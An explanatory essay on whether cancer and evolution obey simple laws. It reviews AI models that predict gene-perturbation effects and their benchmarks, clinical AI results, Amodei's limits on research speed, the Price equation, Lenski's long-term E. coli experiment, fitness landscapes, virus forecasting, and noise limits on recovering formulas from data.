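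The list of hallmarks is short, but nearly all the data must still be stated separately. Researchers cannot use it to predict which hallmark a tumour will acquire next, how long this will take or which drug will work. Yuri Lazebnik objected in 2010 that benign tumours share all the original hallmarks except invasion, so most of the list does not distinguish cancer from benign tumours. The list is also hard to refute because it can expand whenever researchers discover another common trait.

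Biologists also disagree about where cancer starts. Under the somatic mutation theory, which most of them accept, it starts in a cell that collects mutations in the genes that control its growth. Ana Soto and Carlos Sonnenschein argue that it starts in the organisation of a tissue, when signals between cells no longer hold back the cells' natural tendency to multiply. In 2004 they and their colleagues used a chemical that causes cancer to treat either the gland cells or the supporting tissue of rat mammary glands. Tumours grew when they treated the supporting tissue and then added untreated gland cells, but not when they treated only the gland cells.

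In 2015 Martincorena and colleagues found cancer-related mutations in roughly a quarter of the cells in normal, sun-exposed eyelid skin, which is more evidence that mutations are not sufficient to cause cancer. But the tissue theory does not easily explain how leukaemia responds to imatinib. The disease often returns when the drug's target enzyme mutates so that imatinib no longer fits, and other drugs that fit the mutated enzyme can then be effective. Mutations and tissue signals probably both matter, in proportions that differ between cancers.

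In *AI After Drug Development*, Abhishaike Mahajan compares diseases by how many "knobs" their biology gives doctors to turn. Bacteria have machinery that human cells lack, so an antibiotic can block it without harming the patient. Cancer cells are largely identical to healthy ones, and they can evolve to lose the few differences a drug might exploit.

### Predicting the effect of a gene

Learning systems could find such differences without a general theory of cancer. A laboratory can disturb one gene with CRISPR, a tool for editing genes or turning them up and down, and measure how thousands of others respond in each cell. A model that predicted these responses could search for drug targets among far more combinations of genes than anyone can test, since 20,000 human genes form 200 million pairs.

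Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep-learning models on this task. Five were foundation models, which had already trained on large collections of cells. One dataset came from leukaemia cells in which researchers had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other half. The simplest baseline added the logarithms of the two single effects. If gene A doubles the activity of a third gene and gene B quadruples it, the sum predicts an eightfold increase. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this baseline, which used no data on pairs.

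The additive rule is itself a short law, and it usually works. Only 5,035 of 124,000 measured effects, about 4%, clearly departed from it. But a researcher looking for a surprising drug combination wants to find those exceptions, and none of the models found them better than a baseline that always predicted no change.

For single genes absent from training, no deep model consistently beat the average response of the training genes. The best method was a linear model trained on similar experiments in another type of cell. Data from experiments that disturb genes were therefore more useful than huge collections of data from undisturbed cells. The benchmark covered only four datasets, but *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) also reports that a simple method beat the deep models. *Systema* reports that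 averages did about as well as three established methods across ten datasets.

The main reply concerns the scoring. Disturbing one gene leaves most others almost unchanged, so a program that always predicts the average is right about thousands of genes. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* tested 13 measures on 14 datasets, using controls that should score well and others that should score badly. Common measures such as the mean squared error often failed to separate the two. On measures that did, deep models beat the average and the linear baselines, and in some cases the additive rule. A review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, concludes that "the jury is still out" and recommends choosing a measure to suit the intended use.

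### The Virtual Cell Challenge

A public competition has tested such models on unpublished measurements since 2025, much as CASP does for proteins. In the first round, more than 1,200 teams submitted predictions of how human embryonic stem cells respond when researchers turn down particular genes. According to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, almost all models had a higher average error than the baseline, and the winners combined deep learning with ordinary statistics. Scores on another measure rose when teams exaggerated the size of their predicted effects.

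The second round was harder and closer to what cancer researchers need. It used six cell types and provided only measurements of their undisturbed state, with no examples of how any of them responds, according to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026). Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, won with the help of its own atlas of gene disturbances in more than 200 cell types. DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that all of the top seven relied on real experiments. A pharmacy student and his teammate in Cyprus came second using 222 public datasets and no pretrained model, according to Yenidüzen's *UKÜ ekibi Sanal Hücre Yarışması’nda dünya ikincisi oldu*. Both results suggest that measurements of responses still matter more than a sophisticated network.

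Other work from late 2026 also shows uneven progress. *OCCAM* (2026) compared its model with four other trained models and several simple baselines. The model came first among the trained models in 8 of 12 comparisons, but in only 5 of 12 when the baselines were included. In *The Delta Gap* (2026), a simple linear method outperformed every deep variant on a large dataset. The paper also tested predicting a gene's effect by copying the most similar known responses. The correlation was 0.21 when a model chose which responses to copy, and 0.59, an upper bound for this approach, when the choice used the true answer. So the existing data contain much better matches than the model can find, although copying even the best ones leaves much of the response unexplained.

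### Hypotheses from language models

In October 2025 Google and Yale University announced that a language model had generated a new idea for treating cancer. The model, C2S-Scale, has 27 billion parameters and represents a cell as a list of its genes ordered by activity. Many tumours escape the immune system because they display too few of the protein fragments that immune cells recognise. The researchers wanted a drug that would increase this display only where a weak immune signal, interferon, was already present. C2S-Scale simulated the effects of more than 4,000 drugs with and without that signal and identified silmitasertib, which blocks an enzyme called CK2.

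The researchers tested the prediction on a type of human cell that was not in the training data. Silmitasertib alone had no effect and a low dose of interferon had a small one, while the two together increased the display by about 50%. It was a good test because the model had predicted an effect that depends on the cell's surroundings. But the idea was not entirely new, since biologists already knew that CK2 influences immune signalling. The announced test also used cells in a dish, not animals or patients. Coveney and Highfield count the discovery of a potential cancer therapy pathway among the AI claims that nobody has yet substantiated in the clinic.

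Google DeepMind and the University of Pennsylvania took the approach further in December 2026 with CellGemma, a model about a sixth of the size. According to Google's *CellGemma*, the model predicts only how a cell's response differs from the average one, so that the network doesn't use capacity on changes that almost every treatment causes. *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026) reports that it recovered 49% of the signal recoverable from the measurements. Using the average response as the prediction recovered 33%, and the best earlier model with similarly broad coverage recovered 31%.

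Wang and colleagues then looked for ways to help CAR T cells, immune cells that doctors modify to attack a particular protein. Some thyroid tumours carry so little of one such protein, GPNMB, that the modified cells fail to detect them. CellGemma simulated turning down almost every human gene and adding each of 15,000 compounds. *ИИ Google нашёл препараты, которые помогли уничтожить устойчивые опухолевые клетки* (2026) reports that the team tested five compounds on three thyroid cancer cell lines. The best, NVP-BHG712, raised GPNMB in all three and helped CAR T cells kill the cancer cells in two. The others worked in only some of the lines. The killing test brings this result a step closer to treatment than the C2S-Scale result, but five compounds are too few to establish how much better the model's choices are than an experienced biologist's.

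### Results in patients

The strongest results in patients so far do not depend on a new explanation of cancer. A Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, published in full in January 2026, compared AI-supported breast screening with the usual practice of having two radiologists read each scan. Before the next screening, doctors diagnosed 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial showed that AI support was no worse by this measure. AI support also reduced the number of readings by 44%.

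That same month, the drug companies Moderna and Merck reported five-year results for a melanoma vaccine made separately for each patient. An algorithm selects up to 34 targets from the mutations in the patient's tumour, and the vaccine trains the immune system to recognise them. In a trial of 157 people whose melanomas had been surgically removed, adding the vaccine to an immunotherapy drug reduced the risk of relapse or death by 49%. Designing a vaccine for each patient doesn't require a law that covers all tumours. The trial tested the treatment as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the algorithm's choice of targets.

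Mahajan mentions another useful predictor, a test from the company Artera AI that helps identify which men with prostate cancer will benefit from hormone therapy. Its developers trained it on tissue samples from earlier trials, and US regulators have approved it although nobody can state its rule. New drugs are taking longer to win approval. Coveney and Highfield wrote that, as of January 2026, no molecule discovered by AI had received full regulatory approval, and that AI had typically shortened the discovery stage by several months to a year.

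### Five limits on speed

A one-line law of cancer would not make a mouse age faster or a patient's scan come due sooner. Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay, separates such delays from a lack of intelligence. Amodei heads the AI company Anthropic and trained as a biologist. He lists five factors that would limit even a "country of geniuses in a datacenter":

- the speed of the outside world, such as the time cells take to grow
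- missing or poor data
- intrinsic complexity, as in chaotic systems
- constraints from people, including laws on clinical trials
- the laws of physics

Only intrinsic complexity has much to do with whether cancer follows a simple law. Amodei also calls some delays "irreducible", but he means that researchers must repeat certain experiments a minimum number of times to learn what they cannot deduce.

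He expects AI to make the most important biological discoveries at least ten times as frequent, so that 50 to 100 years of progress would take 5 to 10. His main evidence is that past discoveries often came later than they could have. For instance, biologists had known about the natural CRISPR system in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene editor. He doubts that 100 years of progress could happen in one year, because too many experiments would have to succeed the first time.

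Amodei notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades, and considers reductions of 95% or more possible. At 2% a year, death rates would fall by 87% in a century and by 95% in 148 years. Part of the past decline came from people smoking less, which better laboratory research would not have accelerated.

Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* objects that biology may lack the high-quality data that such an AI would need. Funders seem to agree that data are a bottleneck. Biohub's *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data* (2026) announces $1.8 billion in money, data and computing for measurements of cells. Amodei would reply that an AI could design experiments and invent better instruments as well as analyse existing data. Those experiments would still take time, because the cells have to grow.

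### The arithmetic of a faster search

If a fraction p of a programme's time becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole programme becomes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − p) + p/s)

With p = 0.3 and s = 100, the overall speedup is 1/(0.7 + 0.003), or about 1.4. A ten-year programme with three years of discovery and seven of trials would then spend 11 days on discovery and finish in just over seven years. Making discovery instant would save only those 11 days.

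Mahajan, who works for the AI cancer therapy company Noetik, thinks that good ideas for drugs are rarely lacking and that testing them is the expensive part. He puts the failure rate of cancer drugs at 95% and would count a fall to 70% as success. Noetik hopes to achieve this by predicting which patients will respond to a drug, so that a trial does not miss a strong effect in a few people because the drug does nothing for the rest.

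The formula above leaves out this benefit because it covers only a single drug that works. Suppose each failed drug spends three years in trials and each successful one spends seven. At a 95% failure rate, there are 19 failures for every success, so each approved drug requires 19 × 3 + 7 = 64 years of trials. At a 70% failure rate, there are 2.33 failures for every success, and the total falls to 14 years.

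| Change | Time to develop a successful drug | Years of trials per approved drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 64 |
| Discovery 100 times faster | 7 years | 64 |
| Failure rate of 70% instead of 95% | 10 years | 14 |
| Both | 7 years | 14 |

With the same trial capacity, better candidates would produce about 4.6 times as many approved drugs, though each would still take seven years to test. This gain is much larger than the gain from faster discovery. But it depends on predicting how people will respond, and the evidence from CellGemma and its rivals is about cells in dishes.

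Amodei argues that better drugs would also shorten each trial, because trials are slow mainly when drugs barely work. Standard trial statistics partly support this. A typical trial has to continue until about 840 patients have died if the drug cuts the death rate by 20%, but only until about 90 have died if the drug halves it. Regulators also move faster when a benefit is obvious, and Amodei cites the COVID vaccines, which they approved in nine months.

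Ruxandra Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, replies that a trial's chance of success is separate from its speed. Her example is osteoporosis, for which researchers have an unusually reliable animal model, a rat without ovaries. 84% of final-stage osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases, yet only two drugs remain in late development. Broken bones are rare enough that a trial needs 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

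Trials of cancer drugs can often finish sooner by using surrogate endpoints, early measurements that stand in for survival. The US regulator bases about 92% of its approvals for blood cancers on surrogates, and about half of those for solid tumours. Teslo cites a 2015 study in which blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment, a difference the study attributed to the shorter trials. AI could help to find new surrogates in scans or blood samples. But before using one, researchers would have to show that a change in it predicts longer survival, which takes data from long trials. The effort to get bone density accepted as a surrogate in osteoporosis took 12 years.

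## Evolution: general principles and uncertain outcomes

A tumour that becomes resistant to a drug has evolved by natural selection, the same process that shapes species. The principle is simple: if individuals differ, offspring resemble their parents, and individuals with some traits leave more offspring than others, those traits become more common.

Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, 172 years after Newton's *Principia*, although his idea seems much easier. Nielsen told Dwarkesh Patel that animal breeders must have long known much of it, and that Darwin's achievement was to show how much of biology it explains. Patel suggests that natural selection also took longer because the evidence for it was cumulative and concerned the past, whereas Newton could test his theory against the Moon's distance and period.

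Darwin made some specific predictions. In 1862 he examined an orchid from Madagascar with nectar at the bottom of a tube almost 30 cm long, and concluded that a moth with a tongue long enough to reach it must exist. Entomologists described one in 1903. But he could not have used natural selection to predict that such an orchid would evolve.

### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price, an American working in London, expressed evolutionary change as an exact equation. For any measurable trait z,

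Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z̄ is the average of the trait, w is the number of offspring an individual leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is the difference in the trait between an individual's offspring and the individual. The first term is the effect of selection, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second term covers any change in the trait between parents and offspring.

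Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the finches on an island have beaks 8 mm deep and leave one chick each, while the other half have beaks 10 mm deep and leave three. (The example ignores that a chick has two parents.) The averages are 9 mm for beak depth and 2 for chicks. The covariance is the average of w × z minus the product of the two averages, or 19 − 18 = 1, and dividing by 2 gives a first term of 0.5 mm. If the chicks of deep-beaked birds have beaks 0.2 mm shallower than their parents', the second term is −0.15 mm. Adding the two terms shows that the average beak depth rises by 0.35 mm to 9.35 mm. Counting the chicks gives the same answer, since a quarter of them have 8 mm beaks and the rest have 9.8 mm beaks.

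Suppose the weather changes, so that in the next generation the shallow-beaked birds leave three chicks and the deep-beaked birds one. The first term becomes −0.45 mm and the average beak depth falls to 8.9 mm. The equation is correct both times because w and Δz are records of what happened. Nobody could have used it to predict this decrease without already knowing how many chicks each kind of bird would have.

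Peter and Rosemary Grant observed natural selection on beak size reverse direction on Daphne Major, one of the Galápagos islands. A drought in 1977 left mostly large, hard seeds, and the next generation of medium ground finches had beaks about 4% deeper. Heavy rain in 1983 produced plenty of small seeds, and birds with smaller beaks then survived better. Forecasting this reversal would have required knowing the weather years ahead.

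The covariance would change even if the weather were constant, because it depends on how widely the trait varies, and selection changes that variation. An equation for the variation requires a further quantity, such as how lopsided the distribution is, and that quantity requires its own equation, much as in the closure problem in turbulence. Breeders stop this chain by assuming that a fixed share of the parents' difference from the average, called the heritability, passes to the offspring. If the heritability of height is 0.4 and a breeder selects wheat plants 10 cm shorter than average, the next generation should be about 4 cm shorter. This works well for a few generations, until selection has changed the variation.

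### A power law in Lenski's flasks

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started an experiment that keeps the environment as constant as possible. He founded 12 populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from one strain. Every day his team moves 1% of each population to a fresh flask with a little glucose, where the bacteria go through about 6.6 generations before the next transfer. Every 500 generations the team freezes a sample. The frozen bacteria stay alive, so researchers can later grow evolved bacteria in competition with their ancestors. Fitness, w, is the growth rate of the evolved bacteria divided by that of the ancestor in the same flask.

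Fitness rose quickly at first and then more slowly. In 2013 Michael Wiser and colleagues compared two curves for the first 50,000 generations. A hyperbola levels off at a maximum, whereas a power law, w = (1 + bt)^a, keeps rising for ever, though ever more slowly. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, give the best fits as

w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4431)

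w = (1 + 0.00515t)^0.0950

where t is the number of generations.

| Generations | Hyperbola | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| 20,000 | 1.57 | 1.55 |
| 60,000 | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.70 | 2.25 |

The two curves were hard to tell apart by eye from the early data alone, so Lenski and colleagues ran more than 1,100 new competitions with bacteria from generations 40,000 to 60,000. Fitness had risen by 5.1% over that period, while the power law had predicted 3.9% and the hyperbola 1.3%. The power law's prediction was a little low but far closer, and the law has only two constants, so it is a simple law over the range tested.

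The result also holds when fitness is measured differently. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, compare the ratio that Lenski uses with the difference in growth over one daily cycle. Suppose one population grows by 7 units while the ancestor grows by 5, and another grows by 8.5 while the ancestor grows by 6.2. The first has the higher ratio (1.40 against 1.37), but the second has the larger difference (2.3 against 2). When Fink and Manhart re-analysed Lenski's data, the two measures gave the same long-term trend but different fittest populations.

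### Why improvement slows down

One explanation for the slowing is that a helpful mutation helps less in a strain that is already fit. In *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, Lenski describes how the first beneficial mutations had such large effects that fitness rose in steps. Passagem-Santos, Zacarias and Perfeito (2018), in *Power law fitness landscapes and their ability to predict fitness*, report the same pattern of diminishing returns across species and conditions. In 2014 Sergey Kryazhimskiy, Michael Desai and colleagues evolved 640 yeast populations from 64 related strains. The fitter the founding strain, the less fitness its descendants gained, even though the populations acquired different mutations.

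Improvement would also slow if each mutation always had the same effect and the population used up the best ones first, so the curve alone does not establish this cause. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) finds that a slowing fitness curve does little to distinguish such models from ones with epistasis, in which mutations change one another's effects. Counts of the mutations in each population narrow the choice, because they fit a model in which returns diminish early and mutations then keep accumulating with a constant range of effects.

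In 2021 Gautam Reddy and Desai showed how diminishing returns can arise from many small, unrelated interactions. Consider strains that all carry the old version of some gene. Let y be a strain's fitness relative to the average of these strains, and let B be the part of y that comes from interactions between this gene and all the others. Replacing the old version with the new one reverses the sign of B, so the mutation changes fitness by a − 2B, where a is its average effect. A strain with high fitness probably owes some of it to a positive B, which the mutation would turn into a loss. If B accounts for a share v of the variation in fitness, the expected effect of the mutation is

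a − 2vy

With a = 3% and v = 0.1, the mutation raises fitness by 3% in an average strain and by 1% in a strain 10% fitter than average, but lowers it by 1% in a strain 20% fitter than average.

This is a successful coarse-graining, because the straight line appears whatever the individual interactions are, as long as they are many and small. The formula gives an average, and individual strains can lie far from it. It also assumes that strains are random combinations of genes, which isn't true of strains that have survived long selection. Some apparent interactions may come from the choice of fitness measure. In Fink and Manhart's simulations, the effects of two mutations that shorten the delay before growth add up exactly when fitness is measured per daily cycle, but seem to reinforce each other when it is measured per generation.

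### One population learns to use citrate

Lenski's flasks also contain citrate, about 12 molecules for every molecule of glucose. *E. coli* normally cannot feed on it when oxygen is present. By generation 31,500, some cells in one of the 12 populations could, and their descendants soon took over that population. The smooth fitness curves had given no sign of this change. Lenski and colleagues had to leave the population out of their later test of the power law because they could no longer measure its fitness with the standard competition.

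In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) asked whether this required earlier mutations in the population's history or only a very rare mutation that could have occurred in any population at any time. A single success in 12 populations fits both explanations, so they revived frozen bacteria from different dates and let them evolve again. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) reports that none of 8.4 trillion ancestral cells produced a citrate user. Bacteria from later dates did so more often, but no strain from before generation 20,000 succeeded.

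The earlier mutations made the first citrate mutation useful in some strains and harmful in others. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, inserted it into older strains. It seemed to raise the ancestor's fitness by about 1%, close to the limit of what they could measure. Of 23 strains descended from the ancestor, it clearly helped 4 and harmed 11, five of them by more than 20%. Leon and colleagues conclude that early citrate users lost out to cells with much better mutations for using glucose. Some of those glucose mutations then made citrate use harmful. Citrate use could succeed only after further mutations had removed the harm and competition had slowed.

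In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, Minnich and Hovde (2025) deny that history mattered. With citrate as the only food, their bacteria evolved to use it within 12 to 100 generations. When they kept glucose in the flask but transferred the bacteria weekly instead of daily, citrate users appeared after one or two weeks. They used K-12, a strain that needs one mutation for full citrate use, whereas Lenski's strain needs two because one of its genes is broken. They calculate that both mutations together should occur about once in 10¹⁴ cells, roughly the number they say Lenski's experiment had produced.

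Their experiments show that citrate use evolves easily under other conditions, but they do not explain why Lenski's later strains could repeat the change when earlier ones could not. The calculation also treats the two mutations as a single rare event, although cells with the first mutation could multiply before the second arose. Anyone forecasting the change would have needed to know the strain, the timing of the transfers and the mutations already present.

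The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in 1989 that most of evolution depends on its history in this way. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* points out that evolution can depend on its history only if mutations interact, since a mutation that always has the same effect doesn't depend on what came before. Simon Conway Morris, another palaeontologist, takes the opposite view in *Evolution* and stresses convergence, in which separate lineages arrive at the same solution. For example, bacteria and archaea, two ancient groups of single-celled organisms, each evolved a rotating tail for swimming.

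The two patterns can occur together. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* reports that starved populations adapted in very similar ways, although many of the mutations helped only if certain other mutations had occurred first.

### How much do mutations interact within a protein?

Interactions between mutations may be what makes evolution hard to forecast, so it helps to know how common they are. Laboratories can make thousands of versions of a protein and measure how well each one works. If every mutation acted independently, a few measurements would be enough to predict how well every combination works.

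Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024), in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, re-analysed 20 such datasets, each with between 32 and 160,000 possible versions. They define the effect of an amino acid at one site as the average measurement for all versions that have it, minus the average for all versions. For a pair, they also subtract the two single effects, and they treat larger groups in the same way. They add these effects to the overall average and pass the sum through an S-shaped curve, because a measurement has a lowest and a highest possible value.

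Single effects alone explained a median of 91% of the variation in data held back from the fitting. Adding pairs raised the median to 96%, with at least 92% in every dataset, and groups of three added little. *Protein design using structure-based residue preferences* likewise finds that single effects and a curve explain 78% to 95% of the measured effects in several other datasets.

This makes the description much shorter. A protein with 16 variable sites and two possible amino acids at each has 65,536 versions, but a model with single and pair effects needs only 1 + 16 + 120 = 137 numbers, plus two for the curve.

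Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024), in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, replied that the new method finds nothing that older ones had missed. Many earlier studies had measured effects relative to one reference protein, but had fitted them to all the data by regression. For sites with two options, Dupic and colleagues prove that this gives exactly the same predictions. Only the meaning of "single effect" and "interaction" changes. In their example, a protein has two sites and works only if both are mutated:

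| Version | Measured function | Prediction from average single effects |
|---|---|---|
| AB (original) | 0 | −0.25 |
| aB | 0 | 0.25 |
| Ab | 0 | 0.25 |
| ab | 1 | 0.75 |

Neither mutation does anything alone when effects are measured from the original AB, so the whole effect is an interaction. If effects are measured from the average instead, the single effects explain two-thirds of the variation. Both descriptions are correct, but the average effects suggest that a population would improve steadily, while a population at AB gains nothing from either mutation alone.

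Dupic and colleagues also object to the S-shaped curve. In many of the 20 datasets, the measured quantity is already a binding energy, and there is no obvious reason for it to follow such a curve. In one of their own datasets, on an antibody with 16 mutated sites, the best model without the curve included interactions among up to five sites. That model needs 6,885 numbers, 50 times as many as the pair model but about a tenth of the full table.

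Park and colleagues' percentages are good evidence that someone could predict the function of a random version of a protein from a modest sample of versions. They are weaker evidence about evolution, because it proceeds one step at a time from a particular starting point, and a single strong interaction can block its path. The datasets also cover variation at only 3 to 16 sites, whereas a typical protein has hundreds.

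### Landscapes that are hard to climb

Biologists often picture all possible sequences as a landscape in which height is fitness and neighbouring points differ by one mutation. A population climbs by accumulating helpful mutations until it reaches a local peak, where no single mutation would increase its fitness. In 2019 the computer scientist Artem Kaznatcheev asked how long the climb could take.

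It can be very long even if every step leads upwards. Take three sites with two versions each, and suppose that fitness rises along this path:

000 → 001 → 011 → 010 → 110 → 111 → 101 → 100

Each step changes one digit, and the path visits all eight sequences before it reaches the top. A similar path through 20 sites has more than a million steps. In the three-site example, a population could go directly from 000 to 100, since they differ by one mutation. Kaznatcheev described landscapes with a single peak and a short path to it, where a population that always takes the fittest available mutation follows a longer path instead. The number of steps it needs grows exponentially with the number of sites.

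For landscapes with many peaks, Kaznatcheev's result holds whatever rule determines the population's steps. If each site's contribution to fitness can depend on two or more other sites, finding any local peak is as hard as any problem in a large class called PLS. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method solves every problem in this class. If so, no evolutionary process can always reach a peak in a reasonable time, whatever its population size or mutation rate. Kaznatcheev suggests that this could explain why Lenski's bacteria keep improving in an unchanging environment.

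These are worst cases, like the undecidable rows of rule 110. If fitness is assigned to sequences completely at random, a population that accepts any helpful mutation typically gets stuck on a mediocre peak after only a few steps. The number of steps is about the natural logarithm of the number of sites, or seven or eight steps for 1,000 sites. Nobody has measured enough of a natural landscape to know whether it is hard in Kaznatcheev's sense. Lenski's curve also has other explanations, including a very large supply of mutations with small benefits. Some forecasts are possible even on a hard landscape, because a population can gain fitness at a predictable rate while its route remains unknown.

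### Forecasting viruses

Vaccine makers need to know only a virus's next few steps. The World Health Organization (WHO) chooses influenza strains for the northern winter in February, more than six months ahead. In 2014 Marta Łuksza and Michael Lässig proposed a formula for the strains that would spread:

x_i(next year) ∝ x_i(this year) × e^(f_i)

Here x_i is the share of strain i and f_i its estimated fitness. The model lowers f_i for strains with mutations likely to damage the virus's surface protein, and for strains similar to earlier ones, to which many people are immune. In tests on past seasons of H3N2 influenza, it predicted growth for 93% of the large groups of related strains that grew, and decline for 76% of those that declined.

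Simple baselines are hard to beat. In 2021 Pierre Barrat-Charlaix and colleagues examined mutations that were becoming more common in H3N2 influenza. If selection were driving them steadily upwards, mutations that had reached 30% of viruses should reach 100% much more than 30% of the time. They did so about 30% of the time, as they would by chance. Taking the most common amino acid at every position gave a strain close to the future population about as well as a more elaborate method based on the strains' family tree.

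The standard short-term method for forecasting the spread of SARS-CoV-2 variants assumes that each variant has a constant growth advantage. If the ratio of a new variant to the rest rises by 10% a day, the variant's share grows from 1% to 15% after 30 days and 75% after 60. Eslam Abousamra and colleagues reported in 2024 that, in countries that sequenced many samples, such forecasts had a median error of about 0.6 percentage points 30 days ahead. The average error was about 6 points because a few forecasts were far off. The method works only once a variant is spreading.

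EVEscape, which Nicole Thadani, Debora Marks and colleagues published in 2023, is meant to give earlier warning. It scores each possible mutation on whether the protein would still work, whether antibodies can reach the site, and how much the mutation changes the site's chemistry. A neural network trained on related viruses estimates the first. Using only data from before the pandemic, EVEscape did about as well as laboratory tests of thousands of mutations. By May 2023, about half of its top-ranked mutations in the part of the virus that binds to human cells had appeared in patients. But laboratories had by then sequenced so many genomes that even mutations that harm the virus had often appeared, so a fair test has to count how often each one did. EVEscape also doesn't predict when a mutation will spread or which others it will combine with.

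VaxSeer, from Wenxian Shi, Regina Barzilay and colleagues in 2025, combines a protein language model that predicts which influenza strains will dominate with a second model that predicts how well a vaccine would match them. Over ten past seasons, its vaccine choices scored better than the WHO's in nine seasons for H3N2, and equalled or beat them in six for H1N1. The WHO's choices are a strong baseline, but the scores came from laboratory tests of antibodies rather than infections in people, and nobody had to rely on VaxSeer's choices at the time.

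Genome language models, which train on DNA sequences instead of proteins, have so far contributed less to forecasting. For safety reasons, the training data for Evo 2, a large model released in 2025, excluded viruses that infect animals and plants, and the model does poorly on them. In the same year, Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues used related models to design about 300 genomes for a virus that infects bacteria, and 16 of them produced working viruses. This shows that such a model can learn what makes a genome viable, but predicting which viable genome will spread is a different task.

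The largest evolutionary jump of the pandemic came in November 2021 with Omicron, which had more than 30 changes in its spike protein and did not descend from Delta, the dominant variant at the time. Within weeks, researchers could tell from its growth rate that it would replace Delta, but nobody had forecast its combination of mutations.

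## Can data show whether a law is recoverable?

Lenski's team needed many extra competitions between bacteria to tell a power law from a hyperbola. With fewer or noisier measurements, they might have had the better curve among their candidates but been unable to identify it. A search for a law in cancer or evolution could fail for the same reason. It therefore helps to know how good the data must be to reveal a short law, if one exists.

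### How much noise is too much

Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, answer this question for laws that can be written as a formula. They assume that a true formula turns known inputs x into a value, and that random noise shifts each measurement y away from that value. The main alternative to the formula is a constant, under which y does not depend on x. A constant takes almost no space to state, but it leaves more variation in y to record than the formula does.

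Let s be the standard deviation of the noise, V the variance of the true formula's values over the measured range, and N the number of observations. Compared with the constant, the true formula shortens the record of the data by about

(N/2) ln(1 + V/s²)

nats. (A nat is 1.44 bits, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.) The extra cost of using the formula is

Δ + ((k − 1)/2) ln N

Here Δ is the description-length gap, the number of nats that the formula itself takes beyond those for the constant, and k is its number of adjustable parameters. The logarithmic term pays for stating their values. More noise reduces the saving but not the cost, and the two are equal when s reaches

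s× = √[ V / (e^(2Δ/N) N^((k−1)/N) − 1) ]

With V = 1, k = 3, Δ = 10 and 100 observations, the true formula needs an extra 10 + ln 100 = 14.6 nats. If s = 1, it saves 34.7 nats on the data, so its total description is shorter than the constant's. If s = 2, it saves only 11.2 nats, so the constant gives the shorter description even though it is wrong. The two descriptions are equally long when s is about 1.7.

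| Observations | Threshold s× | Share of the variation due to the law at that noise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.7 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 5.4 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 16 | 0.4% |

For large N, the noise threshold grows roughly with the square root of N, so twice the noise requires about four times as many measurements, and enough data can overcome any finite amount of noise.

Beyond the threshold, no method can identify the true formula from the data alone. This is because, according to *Bayesian symbolic regression* (Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, 2025), choosing the shortest total description is the best possible strategy on average if the program's assumptions about which formulas are likely match how laws actually arise. Someone could still guess the right formula or derive it from a theory, but the grounds for believing it would come from outside the data.

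The threshold is only an upper bound, because some third formula may beat the true one at lower noise. In one simulation with 100 observations, the true formula began to lose in some data sets when s was about 0.6, and it lost in nearly all of them when s was above 2. Still, the calculated thresholds came close to the noise levels at which the true formulas stopped being recoverable.

### Guessing the length of an unknown law

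The main assumption is that the law is a closed formula with few variables (the tests used two), built from a fairly small number of basic functions. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues leave open what happens if the data come from something else, such as a differential equation whose solution has no closed formula, which is the usual situation in fluid dynamics. They also assume that the noise follows a bell curve and affects only y.

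Measurement error is a further problem when a program has to calculate rates of change in a moving system. If each position is accurate to 1 mm and the readings are a hundredth of a second apart, the calculated speed has an error of about 140 mm per second. *Integral Bayesian symbolic regression for optimal discovery of governing equations* (2025) reports that methods which estimate rates this way fail to find the true equation even at low levels of noise. Comparing the measured positions with the equation's solution avoids much of this problem.

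A researcher with real data can't look up s×, because Δ is the length of a formula that nobody knows yet. Δ also depends on how formulas are encoded. *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (Desmond, 2025) describes one scheme, in which a formula with m symbols of n different kinds takes m ln n nats, apart from the values of its constants. The formula y = axᵇ + c has seven symbols of five kinds, counting the three parameters as one kind, so it takes about 11 nats.

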